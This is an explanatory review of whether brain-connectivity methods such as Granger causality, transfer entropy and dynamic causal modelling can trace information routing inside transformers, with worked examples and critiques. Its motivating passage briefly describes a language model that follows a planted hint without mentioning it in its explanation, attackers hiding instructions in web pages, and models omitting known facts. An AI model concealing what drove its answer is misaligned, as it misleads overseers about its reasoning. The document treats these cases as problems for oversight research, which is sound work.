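# Can brain connectivity methods reliably trace information routing inside neural networks?

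## Background: inferring who influences whom in brains and in transformers

Brain connectivity methods are statistical techniques that use recorded activity to infer which parts of a brain influence which others. The best known are Granger causality, transfer entropy and dynamic causal modelling. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, also consists of many parts that pass information to one another, and anyone who runs one can record the activity of every part. The brain methods might therefore also show how information travels through a transformer. The question is whether the results would be accurate enough to act on.

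People who oversee AI systems have good reason to want to trace how information moves inside a model. Suppose a tester gives a language model a multiple-choice question with a note saying that option 3 is correct. The model picks option 3 but doesn't mention the note in its written explanation. The tester can't tell whether the note reached the part of the model that produced the answer or whether the model would have picked option 3 anyway. The same uncertainty arises when an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, or when the model knows a fact but leaves it out of its reply.

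The question of what influences a model's output already arises in software security. Many programs insert a user's query or a retrieved document into a prompt, send the prompt to a language model and act on the response. A security tool that tracks untrusted text through such a program needs to know which of the inserted texts the output used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined such calls from 2,103 families of open-source code repositories. In 12–14% of cases, the inserted text never reached the output because the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it or refused the request. A tool will raise false alarms on all of these cases if it assumes that inserted text always reaches the output, but it will miss every real flow if it assumes that the text never does.

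### Wiring, correlation and influence

Suppose Anna and Ben work in different offices connected by a telephone line. The line is *structural connectivity*, a connection through which one could affect the other, whether or not anyone uses it. If a month of records shows that they tend to go home early on the same days, that statistical dependence is *functional connectivity*. The records would look the same if Anna and Ben had never spoken and snow had sent both of them home. *Effective connectivity* is the influence one has on the other, as when Ben leaves because Anna called him.

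The snow is an example of common input, a shared source that makes two things vary together even though neither affects the other. Common input is a problem for nearly every method that works from recordings.

A brain's wiring consists of synapses and fibre pathways. According to Sporns (2007) in *Brain connectivity*, this wiring stays roughly fixed over seconds to minutes, while statistical dependence can come and go within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Influence, unlike correlation, has a direction. A brain's wiring is also hard to map. According to the 2025 paper *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, the nematode worm *C. elegans* was until recently the only adult animal whose complete wiring biologists knew.

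### Granger causality, transfer entropy and dynamic causal modelling

Granger causality comes from economics. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) proposed that one time series causes a second if the first's past improves predictions of the second beyond what all other available information allows, including the second's own past. If the time Anna leaves helps predict when Ben will leave, beyond what Ben's own habits predict, then Anna Granger-causes Ben. Granger also warned that omitting a third series that drives both can produce spurious causality, as would happen if snow sent both of them home but reached Anna's office an hour before Ben's.

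*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) defined transfer entropy, an information-theoretic form of a closely related idea. Transfer entropy is the information, in bits, that the past of one series provides about the next state of another, beyond what that second series' own past provides. The relation between the two series need not be linear.

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) starts from a hypothesis about the mechanism. Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced it in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003) for analysing brain scans. The analyst writes down rival sets of equations for how regions drive one another, fits each set to the recordings, and compares how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity.

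Neuroscientists disagree about what kind of connectivity the two predictive measures estimate. Sporns lists both among the techniques for extracting effective connectivity. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, class them as *directed functional* connectivity because they detect a statistical dependence on the past without specifying how it arose. In their view, only a method with an explicit model of the influences, such as DCM, estimates effective connectivity. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend Granger causality as a measure of "causal effect", by which they mean the drop in prediction error when the analyst takes the interaction into account. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because "effective connectivity"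 in a paper's title may refer to the result of disturbing a system or only of forecasting it.

### How a transformer moves information

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network keeps one running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer of the network computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. After each layer, the residual stream at a position is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and every update so far.

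Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. One component often uses only a small part of this space, so two components can write to separate parts and never interact. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Halfway up a 50-layer model, they estimate, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many signals must therefore share the same dimensions, and a recording of the stream captures them mixed together.

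Each layer has two parts. The first contains several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For the position it is working on, a head does the following:

- It computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from the current position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position gets.
- It computes a "value" vector from each of those positions, which holds the content on offer.
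- It blends the values in proportion to the weights and adds a transformed version of the blend to the current position's stream.

A head thus computes separately where to copy from and what to copy. The second part of the layer is a *feed-forward block*, which processes each position by itself. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

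*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "A scared, winged creature" as an illustration. The stream at "creature" must lead to a prediction of the next word, presumably a verb. Attention heads can bring in what the model has computed at "scared" and "winged", and the feed-forward blocks then process the combined information.

Attention is the only route from one position to another in a transformer, because everything else in the network acts on one position at a time. Xu and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that if no chain of attention links leads from an input to a later position, a small change in that input has no first-order effect there. The result does not cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information across positions.

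Within one pass through the network, information moves only up through the layers and forward along the text, directions that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls vertical and horizontal. A head in layer 10 cannot use something that an earlier position computes only in layer 20, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that the head may have to compute the same thing itself. Two places in a transformer can therefore hold the same information even though neither got it from the other. Information from the upper layers can return to the bottom only when the model emits a token that becomes new input.

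All this wiring can be inspected directly. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer takes in of what the earlier one wrote. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for the human brain.

### What "information goes from A to B" can mean

Let A be the tester's note and B the position where the model produces its answer. Saying that information goes from A to B can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

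The claim that A influences B may mean only that A *could* influence B. This depends on the wiring, and in an ordinary transformer the wiring nearly always allows it. The note can influence the answer because it comes first and attention heads connect the two. Xu and colleagues remark that attention gives every input at least a little weight. Complete knowledge of the wiring would be a triumph in neuroscience, but in a transformer the tester learns almost nothing from it about whether the note did influence the answer.

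The report may instead mean that B's activity *carries* information found in A. One can test this by trying to recover the note's content from B's activity. Even if this succeeds, the information may not affect the answer, or it may have come from somewhere else. For example, if the model works out for itself that option 3 is right, B's activity will agree with the note whether or not the note played any part.

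Or it may mean that *changing A changes B on this input*. This is the claim the tester cares about, and they can check it by removing the note, or making it recommend option 2, and seeing whether the answer changes. The claim is limited to one input because attention weights depend on the text, so a route that carries the note on one question may carry nothing on the next. Influence in brains shifts in a similar way. In the 2026 experiments of *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, signals from stimulated neurons that encoded the task spread differently depending on which choice the animal was making, but only while it was still deciding.

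One of the calls that Xu and colleagues examined shows how much the claims can differ. The prompt contained a query and a delimiter. The query determined the output, a short verdict to which the model assigned a probability close to 1, and the delimiter did not affect it. Methods that measure attention flagged the delimiter because the model had attended to it. Methods that measure sensitivity to small changes missed the query because such changes barely shift the output probabilities when one of them is already close to 1.

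Removing an input is a stronger test, but it can also fail. If the prompt contains the same content twice, removing one copy leaves the output unchanged because the model can still use the other. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with duplicated content, the removal test scored between 54.0 and 68.8 at telling used inputs from unused ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. "Changing A changes B" is therefore the right claim to test, but a null result from one change does not refute it.

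### Observing and intervening

Granger causality and transfer entropy look for patterns in recordings of a system. In an intervention, the analyst sets part of the system to a value it would not otherwise have had and records what follows. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) describes the difference as one between how much knowing the source's state helps predict the destination and how much changing that state alters the destination.

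An example from Schreiber shows why answering the first question does not answer the second. In recordings of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breath rate than the other way round. This fitted the patient's breathing, which came in bursts that seemed to begin whenever the heart rate crossed a threshold. But Schreiber conceded that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. Altering the heart rate directly would test that possibility, which a longer recording of the same two signals could not rule out.

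Observation can also miss a real influence. Lizier and Prokopenko studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, small patterns called gliders travel across a regularly repeating background. In the background, transfer entropy between neighbours is almost zero because each cell's own past already predicts its future. Yet changing a neighbour there would have changed the cell, and an interventional measure, which captures the effect of such changes, was about as high in the background as in the gliders. Averaged over the whole system, transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when conditioned on the other neighbour's state, while the interventional measure was 0.523 bits.

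Lizier and Prokopenko consider transfer entropy valid for studying computation. It clearly picks out the automaton's gliders, which in their view are where the automaton transmits new information. They recommend establishing the causes by intervention wherever possible, and only then using transfer entropy to measure how much information each cause transfers.

DCM falls between observation and intervention. Its original form treats the stimuli in an experiment as known perturbations of the brain. However, researchers estimate the influences among regions by fitting equations, without disturbing each region individually.

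That would be hard to do in a brain. Even in the single-cell experiments, the effect of one typical neuron on another was too weak to establish in a practical number of trials, so the experimenters averaged over many pairs. Anyone who has a transformer's weights can change a single number at one position in one layer, rerun the identical input and compare the results.

One reason to apply observational methods to a transformer anyway is that they can take less computation. A model with 50 layers of 50 heads has about three million pairs of heads in which one sits in a later layer than the other, and the influence within each pair may differ from input to input. A single recorded pass covers all of them. The tool that Xu and colleagues built reads a call in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, whereas a second language model takes about 13 seconds per input to judge whether the output used it. Another reason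 is that observational methods can be used when an investigator has only stored activity from a past run, and not the model, and so cannot intervene. These advantages matter little unless the patterns in a recording agree with what an intervention would have shown.

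## What Granger causality and transfer entropy can and cannot identify

To compute Granger causality from X to Y, an analyst forecasts Y twice and compares the errors. The first forecast uses only Y's own past. The second also uses X's past:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + eₜ

Yₜ = c₁Yₜ₋₁ + c₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + uₜ

Each equation is an *autoregression*, a weighted sum of past values plus an error (e in the first, u in the second). The analyst picks the weights that make the errors smallest. Ding, Chen and Bressler (2006), in *Granger Causality*, measure the influence as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

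F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(u) ]

If X's past does not improve the prediction, the two error variances are equal and F is 0. If including it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Transfer entropy compares uncertainties instead of errors. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. With a vertical bar for "given", transfer entropy is

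T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | Y's past) − H(Yₜ | Y's past and X's past)

This difference is a *conditional mutual information*, the information that X's past and Y's present share given Y's past.

*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that F = 2T, with both measures in natural-log units, when all the series are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any set of their values follows a (multivariate) bell curve. The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance, so the difference between two such entropies is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances. In bits, T is ½ log₂ of the same ratio, so halving the variance of the forecast error gives a T of half a bit.

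For Gaussian data, then, the two measures differ only in their units. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out that nonlinear versions of Granger causality add nothing in this case, because the two linear forecasts already capture the whole entropy difference. With other data, transfer entropy can detect dependence that linear forecasts miss, but it is harder to estimate. Statisticians know how F behaves in large samples when X has no influence, so they can test whether a result is significant. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy.

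### Four small systems

Four systems small enough to work out by hand show where the formulas give misleading results. In each, the analyst wants to know whether X influences Y, and Z is a third variable.

Transfer entropy from X to Y can be positive even when X influences Y only through a third signal, Z. Suppose X is random noise with variance 1, drawn afresh at each step. One step later, Z copies X and adds its own noise, also with variance 1. One step after that, Y copies Z and adds its own noise, again with variance 1. Y then has variance 3, and its own past does not help to predict it. X's past reduces the error variance from 3 to 2, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is ½ log₂(3/2), or 0.29 bits. A connectivity map based on this value would show a direct link from X to Y that doesn't exist.

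The remedy is to include Z's past in both forecasts. Z then belongs to the *conditioning set*, the variables the analyst treats as known when testing whether X adds anything. The error variance is now 1 with or without X's past, so the conditional transfer entropy from X to Y is 0. The same test detects the real link from Z to Y. When the forecast already includes X's past, adding Z's past cuts the error variance from 2 to 1, a conditional transfer entropy of half a bit.

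Common input is more misleading because X and Y don't influence each other at all. In this example, Z drives both, reaching X after one step and Y after two, and every noise variance is again 1. Y's variance is 2. X's latest value is a noisy record of the signal about to reach Y, so using it to predict Y lowers the error variance to 1.5. Transfer entropy is 0.21 bits from X to Y and 0 in the other direction, which looks just like a one-way influence, as with the snow that reached Anna's office an hour before Ben's. Conditioning on Z reduces the transfer entropy from X to Y to 0.

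Ding and colleagues simulated both problems. In one network of five nodes, the first node drove the second after two time steps and the third after three. A pairwise analysis gave a false link from the second node to the third. Conditional Granger causality removed it, along with the indirect links, and recovered the true network. They also analysed recordings from a macaque holding down a lever. Pairwise analysis indicated that the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, influenced parietal area 7a. This influence lost significance when they conditioned on another parietal area, 7b. That fits the anatomy, since fibres run from the somatosensory cortex to 7b and from 7b to 7a, and anatomists know of no direct pathway. The correction was possible because 7b was among the 15 sites with electrodes.

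The remaining two systems are logic gates, whose output depends on two inputs. Let X and Z be independent coin tosses. In an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, Y is 1 if exactly one of them was 1 at the previous step. Knowing only X gives even odds of guessing Y, so X alone transfers 0 bits, and so does Z. But X and Z together determine Y, and flipping X always flips Y. Given Z, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit.

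Suppose Y is the output of an AND gate whose inputs, X and Z, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. When X is 0, Y is always 0, and when X is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.31 bits. The transfer entropy from Z is the same. Together they total 0.62 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of Y's entropy unaccounted for.

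| System | Does X influence Y? | T(X→Y), in bits | T(X→Y) given Z, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X to Z to Y | Only through Z | 0.29 | 0 |
| Common input from Z, reaching X first | No | 0.21 | 0 |
| XOR gate with inputs X and Z | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate with inputs X and Z | Yes | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested all 16 two-input logic gates. Pairwise transfer entropy correctly measured information flow for the six gates in which at most one input matters. It fell 0.19 bits short for the eight AND-type gates and missed the entire bit for XOR and its inverse. The practical effect of these errors depends on how often a system uses such gates, which they then tested in artificially evolved circuits.

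### The objection that transfer entropy is not a flow

Conditioning on Z correctly shows whether X directly influences Y in all four systems. However, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that the conditional figure does not measure how much information travelled from X to Y. They say that information flows from X to Y only if Y now contains information attributable solely to X's past.

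Their first example has two series. X is a fresh coin toss at each step, and Y's next value is the XOR of X's last value and Y's own last value. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which suggests that X sends Y one bit per step. But X's past alone gives no information about Y's next value. Y's past also gives 1 bit about Y's next value once X's past is known, so an analyst who conditioned on X's past instead would conclude that the bit came from Y. Neither attribution is right, because the bit depends on both pasts jointly, and transfer entropy can therefore overstate flow. Their second example, the XOR gate with two separate inputs, shows that it can also understate influence, since pairwise transfer entropy is 0 even though the inputs strongly influence the output.

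James and colleagues think the underlying mistake is to treat conditioning on Z as subtracting Z's contribution and leaving X's. Conditioning measures what X adds once Z is known, which can be more than X gives alone, as both gates show. They also object to drawing the results as a network of arrows between pairs of variables, because in the XOR gate every pair is independent and the dependence exists only among all three. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami accept the examples but attribute the fault to Shannon's mutual information itself, which relates only two variables at a time.

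How serious this is depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who asks only whether changing X would change Y can accept the result in the first example, since flipping X does flip Y, but would be wrong to conclude that Y now holds a copy of X. The second example is worse for this analyst because transfer entropy misses a real influence. James and colleagues do not dispute that transfer entropy measures how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

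### Corrections, and the data they need

Sun and Bollt proposed causation entropy, the measure in the last column of the table, which is transfer entropy conditioned on the pasts of other series. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) gives exact results for Gaussian processes on simple networks. On a branching tree, ordinary transfer entropy produced many false links, whereas causation entropy was positive only for direct links. The false links arise in the same way as with the common input above, because a signal from the root reaches nodes on short branches before nodes on long ones.

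Causation entropy also detects the XOR gate, but it gives 1 bit for each input although Y's entropy is only 1 bit. Adding the sources one at a time avoids this double counting. Lizier and Prokopenko start with the information that Y's own past provides about Y, then add the information from each source given those already counted, so the terms sum to the total information about Y from its past and the sources. Each source's share depends on the order in which the sources are added. In the AND gate, the first input gets 0.31 bits and the second gets 0.50, whichever input comes first.

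*Partial information decomposition* attempts to divide the total without this arbitrariness. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains its two main ideas with letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and another contains the key, neither is useful alone, and the information is *synergistic*. If both letters contain the same unencrypted message, the information is *redundant*. The information that X and Z together give about Y is then the sum of four parts: redundant information, information unique to X, information unique to Z, and synergistic information.

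This explains why pairwise and conditional measures err in opposite directions. A pairwise measure includes X's unique part and the part redundant with Z. Conditioning on Z removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. Transfer entropy already conditions on Y's own past, so it too contains a unique and a synergistic part. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, call these state-independent and state-dependent transfer, because the second depends on Y's state. James and colleagues think the unique part might serve as a measure of flow if anyone could measure it.

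Researchers do not agree on how to calculate this decomposition. Recordings yield three quantities (the information from X, from Z, and from both together), but the decomposition has four unknowns, so it also requires a definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and no consensus, and some of the properties that researchers want from a definition are mutually incompatible. The original definition found one bit of redundancy between two independent coin tosses when the target was a copy of both. The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. In one example from *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), the transfer is entirely state-independent under one definition and entirely state-dependent under another. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) drops the requirement that the parts sum to a total, on the ground that information, unlike matter,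 is not conserved.

Even if researchers agreed on a definition, the number of parts would be a problem. Two sources give four parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. Decomposing hundreds of components is infeasible unless the analyst first merges them into a few groups.

Conditional Granger causality is the easiest of the corrections to estimate. Ding and colleagues count m × p² weights in a linear model of p channels with m past steps. With one number from each of 2,500 attention heads and a single past step, that is 6.25 million weights. Transfer entropy without a linear model needs far more data. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017) report in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* that the number of observations required grows exponentially with the number of past values in the calculation. Neural networks can now estimate transfer entropy, as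 the transformer in *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) does, but they still have to learn the dependence between signals from examples.

Suppose that Y is 1 when an odd number of ten binary inputs are 1. Any nine of the inputs give no information about Y, so the analyst must condition on all nine others to see the effect of the tenth. The recording must contain all 1,024 combinations of the inputs, preferably many times each. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest a common shortcut, which is to build the conditioning set one source at a time, always adding the source that contributes most given those already chosen. This fails at the first step for XOR gates such as this one, because no input contributes anything by itself.

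### Prediction and causal effect

Even with better conditioning and more data, recordings alone cannot always distinguish one causal structure from another. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two systems that produce identical recordings. Each has two units that hold opposite values, 0 and 1, at the start. In the first system, each unit copies the other's last value at every step. In the second, each unit ignores the other and reverses its own last value. Either way, one unit runs 0, 1, 0, 1 while the other runs 1, 0, 1, 0. Transfer entropy is 0 in both systems because each unit's past already predicts its future. If an experimenter changed one unit, the other would change at the next step only in the first system.

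No statistic computed from those recordings could distinguish the two systems. Ay and Polani therefore define *information flow* by intervention. The experimenter sets the source to various values, holds selected other variables fixed, and computes how much information the target then carries about the source. The flow is 1 bit for the copying units and 0 for the reversing units.

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) call this example "somewhat unfair" to transfer entropy because no observer could do better. So they let each unit miscopy with a small probability, which makes a copying system recognisable from its recordings, but transfer entropy still gives the wrong answer. They compare it with their own measure, *causal strength*, which is how far the system's behaviour departs from normal when a link is cut. To cut the link from X to Y, they feed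 Y random values drawn from X's usual distribution. With patients and a vaccine, this would mean giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

With a 10% error rate, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits and a causal strength of 0.53. At 1% the figures are 0.06 and 0.92, and at 0.1% they are 0.01 and 0.99. Transfer entropy approaches 0 as Y copies X more accurately. X's last value was itself a copy of Y's value one step earlier, so the better the copying, the more completely Y's own past predicts the value X is about to send.

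Janzing and colleagues proved that conditional mutual information never exceeds causal strength, and that the two are equal when the causes of Y are independent of one another. When the causes are correlated, conditional mutual information can severely understate their influence. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives such a reduction for both measures. For example, suppose Y equals X plus noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1, and a third variable Z has no effect on Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y given Z is 0.50 bits if X and Z are uncorrelated, 0.13 bits if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.01 bits if it is 0.99, even though raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in all three cases.

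Leaving a variable that drives both X and Y out of the conditioning set produces false links, but including a variable that nearly duplicates X hides true ones. A network that computes without noise can contain exact duplicates, and conditioning on one reduces the measured influence of the other to 0.

An analyst can compute causal strength from recordings, without an experiment, if the wiring is known, no hidden variable drives two of the recorded ones, and the recordings include the relevant combinations of values. The last condition fails when one variable is an exact copy of another. Ay and Polani give an example in which X and Y are always equal in the recordings and both feed into Z. One possible mechanism sets Z equal to X. Another does the same when X and Y agree but sets Z by a coin toss when they differ, which never happens unless someone intervenes. Both mechanisms produce the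 same recordings, but the information flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit under the first and 0.31 bits under the second.

Researchers who agree on the need to intervene disagree about which intervention to make. Suppose Y is the XOR of X and Z, and X is a near-perfect copy of Z. Ay and Polani's flow from X to Y, with Z held fixed, is then close to 0, because fixing Z almost fixes X. Janzing and colleagues object that the link matters, since cutting it would change Y from almost always 0 to a coin toss. Their own measure misses the influence of redundant links. If three units each carry a copy of the same bit and Y takes the majority, cutting any one link has no effect, so each link has a strength of 0, although the three together carry 1 bit. The removal test fails on duplicated prompt text for the same reason.

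When no one can intervene, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend measuring transfer entropy conditioned only on the target's other direct causes. In their cellular automaton, transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour and 16 past states of the cell fell far short of the interventional measure. When they replaced the 16 past states with the one that directly affects the cell, it rose to 0.521 bits, against 0.523 for the interventional measure. This agreement depends on conditioning on exactly the direct causes, which are usually what the analyst is trying to find. Without such conditioning, they measured substantial transfer from a cell two places away, which cannot affect the target in a single step under the automaton's rule.

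### When Granger causality does recover causes

Granger causality can identify causes under the right conditions. Suppose that X is not a direct cause of Y, and that the analyst's forecast already includes the pasts of all the variables that are. Anything X contributes must then pass through those variables, so X's past cannot improve the forecast. Statisticians call the principle behind this the causal Markov condition. It follows that a nonzero result reveals a direct link, provided that the following assumptions hold:

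- **No hidden common input.** The recording includes every variable that drives two or more of the others.
- **A complete conditioning set.** The forecast includes all the other direct causes of Y, and reaches far enough back in time. If it includes too little of Y's own past, information that Y already held will seem to have come from X.
- **Causes that precede their effects in the data.** An influence that acts faster than the sampling rate appears as a correlation between the two series' forecast errors. Ding and colleagues call this "instantaneous causality", and it has no direction.
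- **Stationarity.** The mean and covariance of the series do not change during the recording.
- **A suitable model.** Ordinary Granger causality assumes linear dependence and Gaussian errors of constant variance. Transfer entropy drops this assumption in return for more data.

A result of zero rules out a direct link only under three further assumptions. First, X must vary in ways that the conditioning set does not already predict, so X cannot be an exact copy of anything in that set. Second, the forecasting model must be able to represent X's influence. A weighted sum cannot represent XOR, so linear Granger causality stays at 0 for that gate even after conditioning on the other input. Third, the recording must include the situations in which X makes a difference. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If the two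 never coincide in the data, except when something else has already started a fire, transfer entropy cannot detect the link.

Cekic and colleagues advise analysts to examine the forecast errors before interpreting a result. Patterns left in the errors can reveal a poor model or too short a history. This check may miss a hidden driver, however, because X can stand in for the missing variable and make the forecast look good. Barnett and colleagues, who consider Granger causality useful, accept that only perturbing a system identifies its physical causes unambiguously.

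## Dynamic causal modelling and the dispute over it

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM), unlike the two forecasting measures, treats the recorded signals as by-products of hidden activity and tries to infer that activity. The analyst therefore needs a model of how the scanner turns brain regions' activity into a recording, as well as equations for how the regions drive one another. If all the equations are right, the fitted numbers describe what would happen to one region if someone changed another. Most of the dispute over DCM is about how anyone could tell whether the equations are right.

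### From hidden activity to a recording

The original version of DCM describes the hidden activity with one equation:

ż = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …) z + Cu

Here z is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each region, and ż is how fast each number is changing. The experimental inputs make up u, and each is 1 while its stimulus is present and 0 otherwise. The analyst estimates the numbers in A, B and C:

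- A contains the fixed couplings, the influence that regions have on one another throughout the experiment.
- B contains the changes in those couplings while a particular input is on. Paying attention to a moving object, for example, might strengthen the influence of one visual region on another.
- C contains the driving inputs, the direct effects of the stimuli on the regions.

Setting an entry of A to zero removes an arrow from the wiring diagram. The analyst chooses which entries to set to zero before fitting the model. Fales, Song and Lazar (2026) point out in *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* that DCM therefore cannot detect an interaction the analyst left out.

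*Spectral Dynamic Causal Modelling* (Novelli, Friston and Razi, 2023) defines a coupling as the rate at which the target responds to a change in the source while everything else stays fixed. Couplings are measured in hertz, or change per second, so with a coupling of 0.5 Hz, one unit of activity in the source makes the target's activity rise at first by half a unit per second. Each region also has a negative coupling to itself, which makes its activity die away once the input stops.

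A second set of equations links this activity to the recording. Novelli and colleagues compare the activity to lightning and the recording to thunder. An observer who hears only the thunder can work out when the lightning struck, given a model of how sound travels. Functional MRI (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen. According to the review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, the blood-oxygen response typically peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity, and its shape varies between regions and between people. Standard DCM describes this response with four more differential equations, whose parameters the analyst also has to estimate. This step would be unnecessary for a transformer, because its activity can be recorded exactly.

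The fitting is Bayesian. Each unknown number starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values, which is updated with the data to give a posterior distribution. The priors on the couplings are bell curves centred on zero, so the estimates stay near "no influence" unless the data support another value. Most software approximates the posterior with another bell curve, centred on the best-fitting values it finds. The search for these values can stop at a local peak, where any small change worsens the fit even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Fales and colleagues add that such approximations often understate the uncertainty, which makes a coupling look better established than it is.

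Even a perfect search would leave some ambiguity. Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Granger causality revisited* that many combinations of parameters can produce the same responses to random input, so the choice between them depends on the priors. They also demonstrate an advantage of DCM, which models random fluctuations in neural activity separately from measurement noise, whereas an ordinary autoregression lumps them together. In their simulations of one source driving another, Granger causality found the true direction when there was little measurement noise but became unreliable when there was more. In principle, DCM can estimate this noise and remove its effect. However, they generated the simulations with a model from DCM's own software, so DCM's equations were correct for these data by construction.

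### Two rivals that differ by one arrow

Suppose volunteers in a scanner watch shapes moving about on a screen. The motion drives V5, a region that responds to movement, and V5 drives the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), a region that helps people interpret social behaviour. The analyst wants to know whether pSTS also influences V5. Let x₁ be the activity of V5 and x₂ that of pSTS:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + a x₂ + c u

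ẋ₂ = 0.5 x₁ − x₂

One model sets a to 0, so there is no return arrow. The other estimates a from the data.

Suppose the true values of a and c are 0.4 and 1. While the motion continues, V5 settles at an activity of 1.25 and pSTS at 0.625. The model without the return arrow reproduces both figures exactly if c is 1.25, so a steady response cannot show whether the arrow exists. The models differ only while the activity is changing. Two seconds after the motion stops, V5's activity has fallen to 0.17 in the model without the arrow but only to 0.32 in the model with it, because pSTS is still exciting V5. The scanner measures this difference through a blood response that lasts many seconds. A slower blood response in V5 could produce much the same signal, and the analyst is estimating that response from the same recording.

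DCM chooses between the models by their *evidence*, which is the probability each model gives to the recorded data, averaged over all the parameter values that its priors allow. A model with an unnecessary arrow spreads its predictions over many outcomes that did not happen, which lowers the average. Calculating the evidence exactly is usually infeasible, so the software approximates its logarithm with the (negative) *free energy*, which equals the model's accuracy minus a penalty for complexity. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) found in simulations that free energy picked the right model more reliably than AIC and BIC, two simpler criteria that penalise the number of parameters.

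Suppose the return arrow improves accuracy by 5 units and adds 2 units of complexity. The log evidence rises by 3, so the data are e³, or about 20, times as likely under the model with the arrow as under the model without it. If the analyst considered the two models equally likely beforehand, the model with the arrow now has a probability of 95%. But this figure assumes that one of the two models is true. If a third region drives both V5 and pSTS, both models are wrong, yet their calculated probabilities still add up to 100%.

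Garrido, Kilner and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison in *Dynamic causal modelling of evoked potentials*. They recorded brain responses to frequent events and to rare ones among them, then tested whether the difference came from changes in forward connections, backward connections or both. The forward model did better than the backward one in all but one volunteer. This consistency is hard to explain by chance, but an error in the equations that favoured the forward model in everyone would also produce it.

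### How many diagrams there are, and how few anyone tests

A network of n regions has n(n − 1) possible arrows, one from each region to each of the others. Each arrow is either present or absent, so there are 2 to the power n(n − 1) possible wiring diagrams.

| Regions | Possible arrows | Possible diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 6 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

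These figures count only the arrows in A. The analyst must also decide which couplings the task changes and which regions the stimuli drive. For one experiment with four regions, *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* puts the total at about ten billion models, most of them implausible from the start. Published studies at the time typically compared fewer than 15, so the paper's own comparison of 48 was large.

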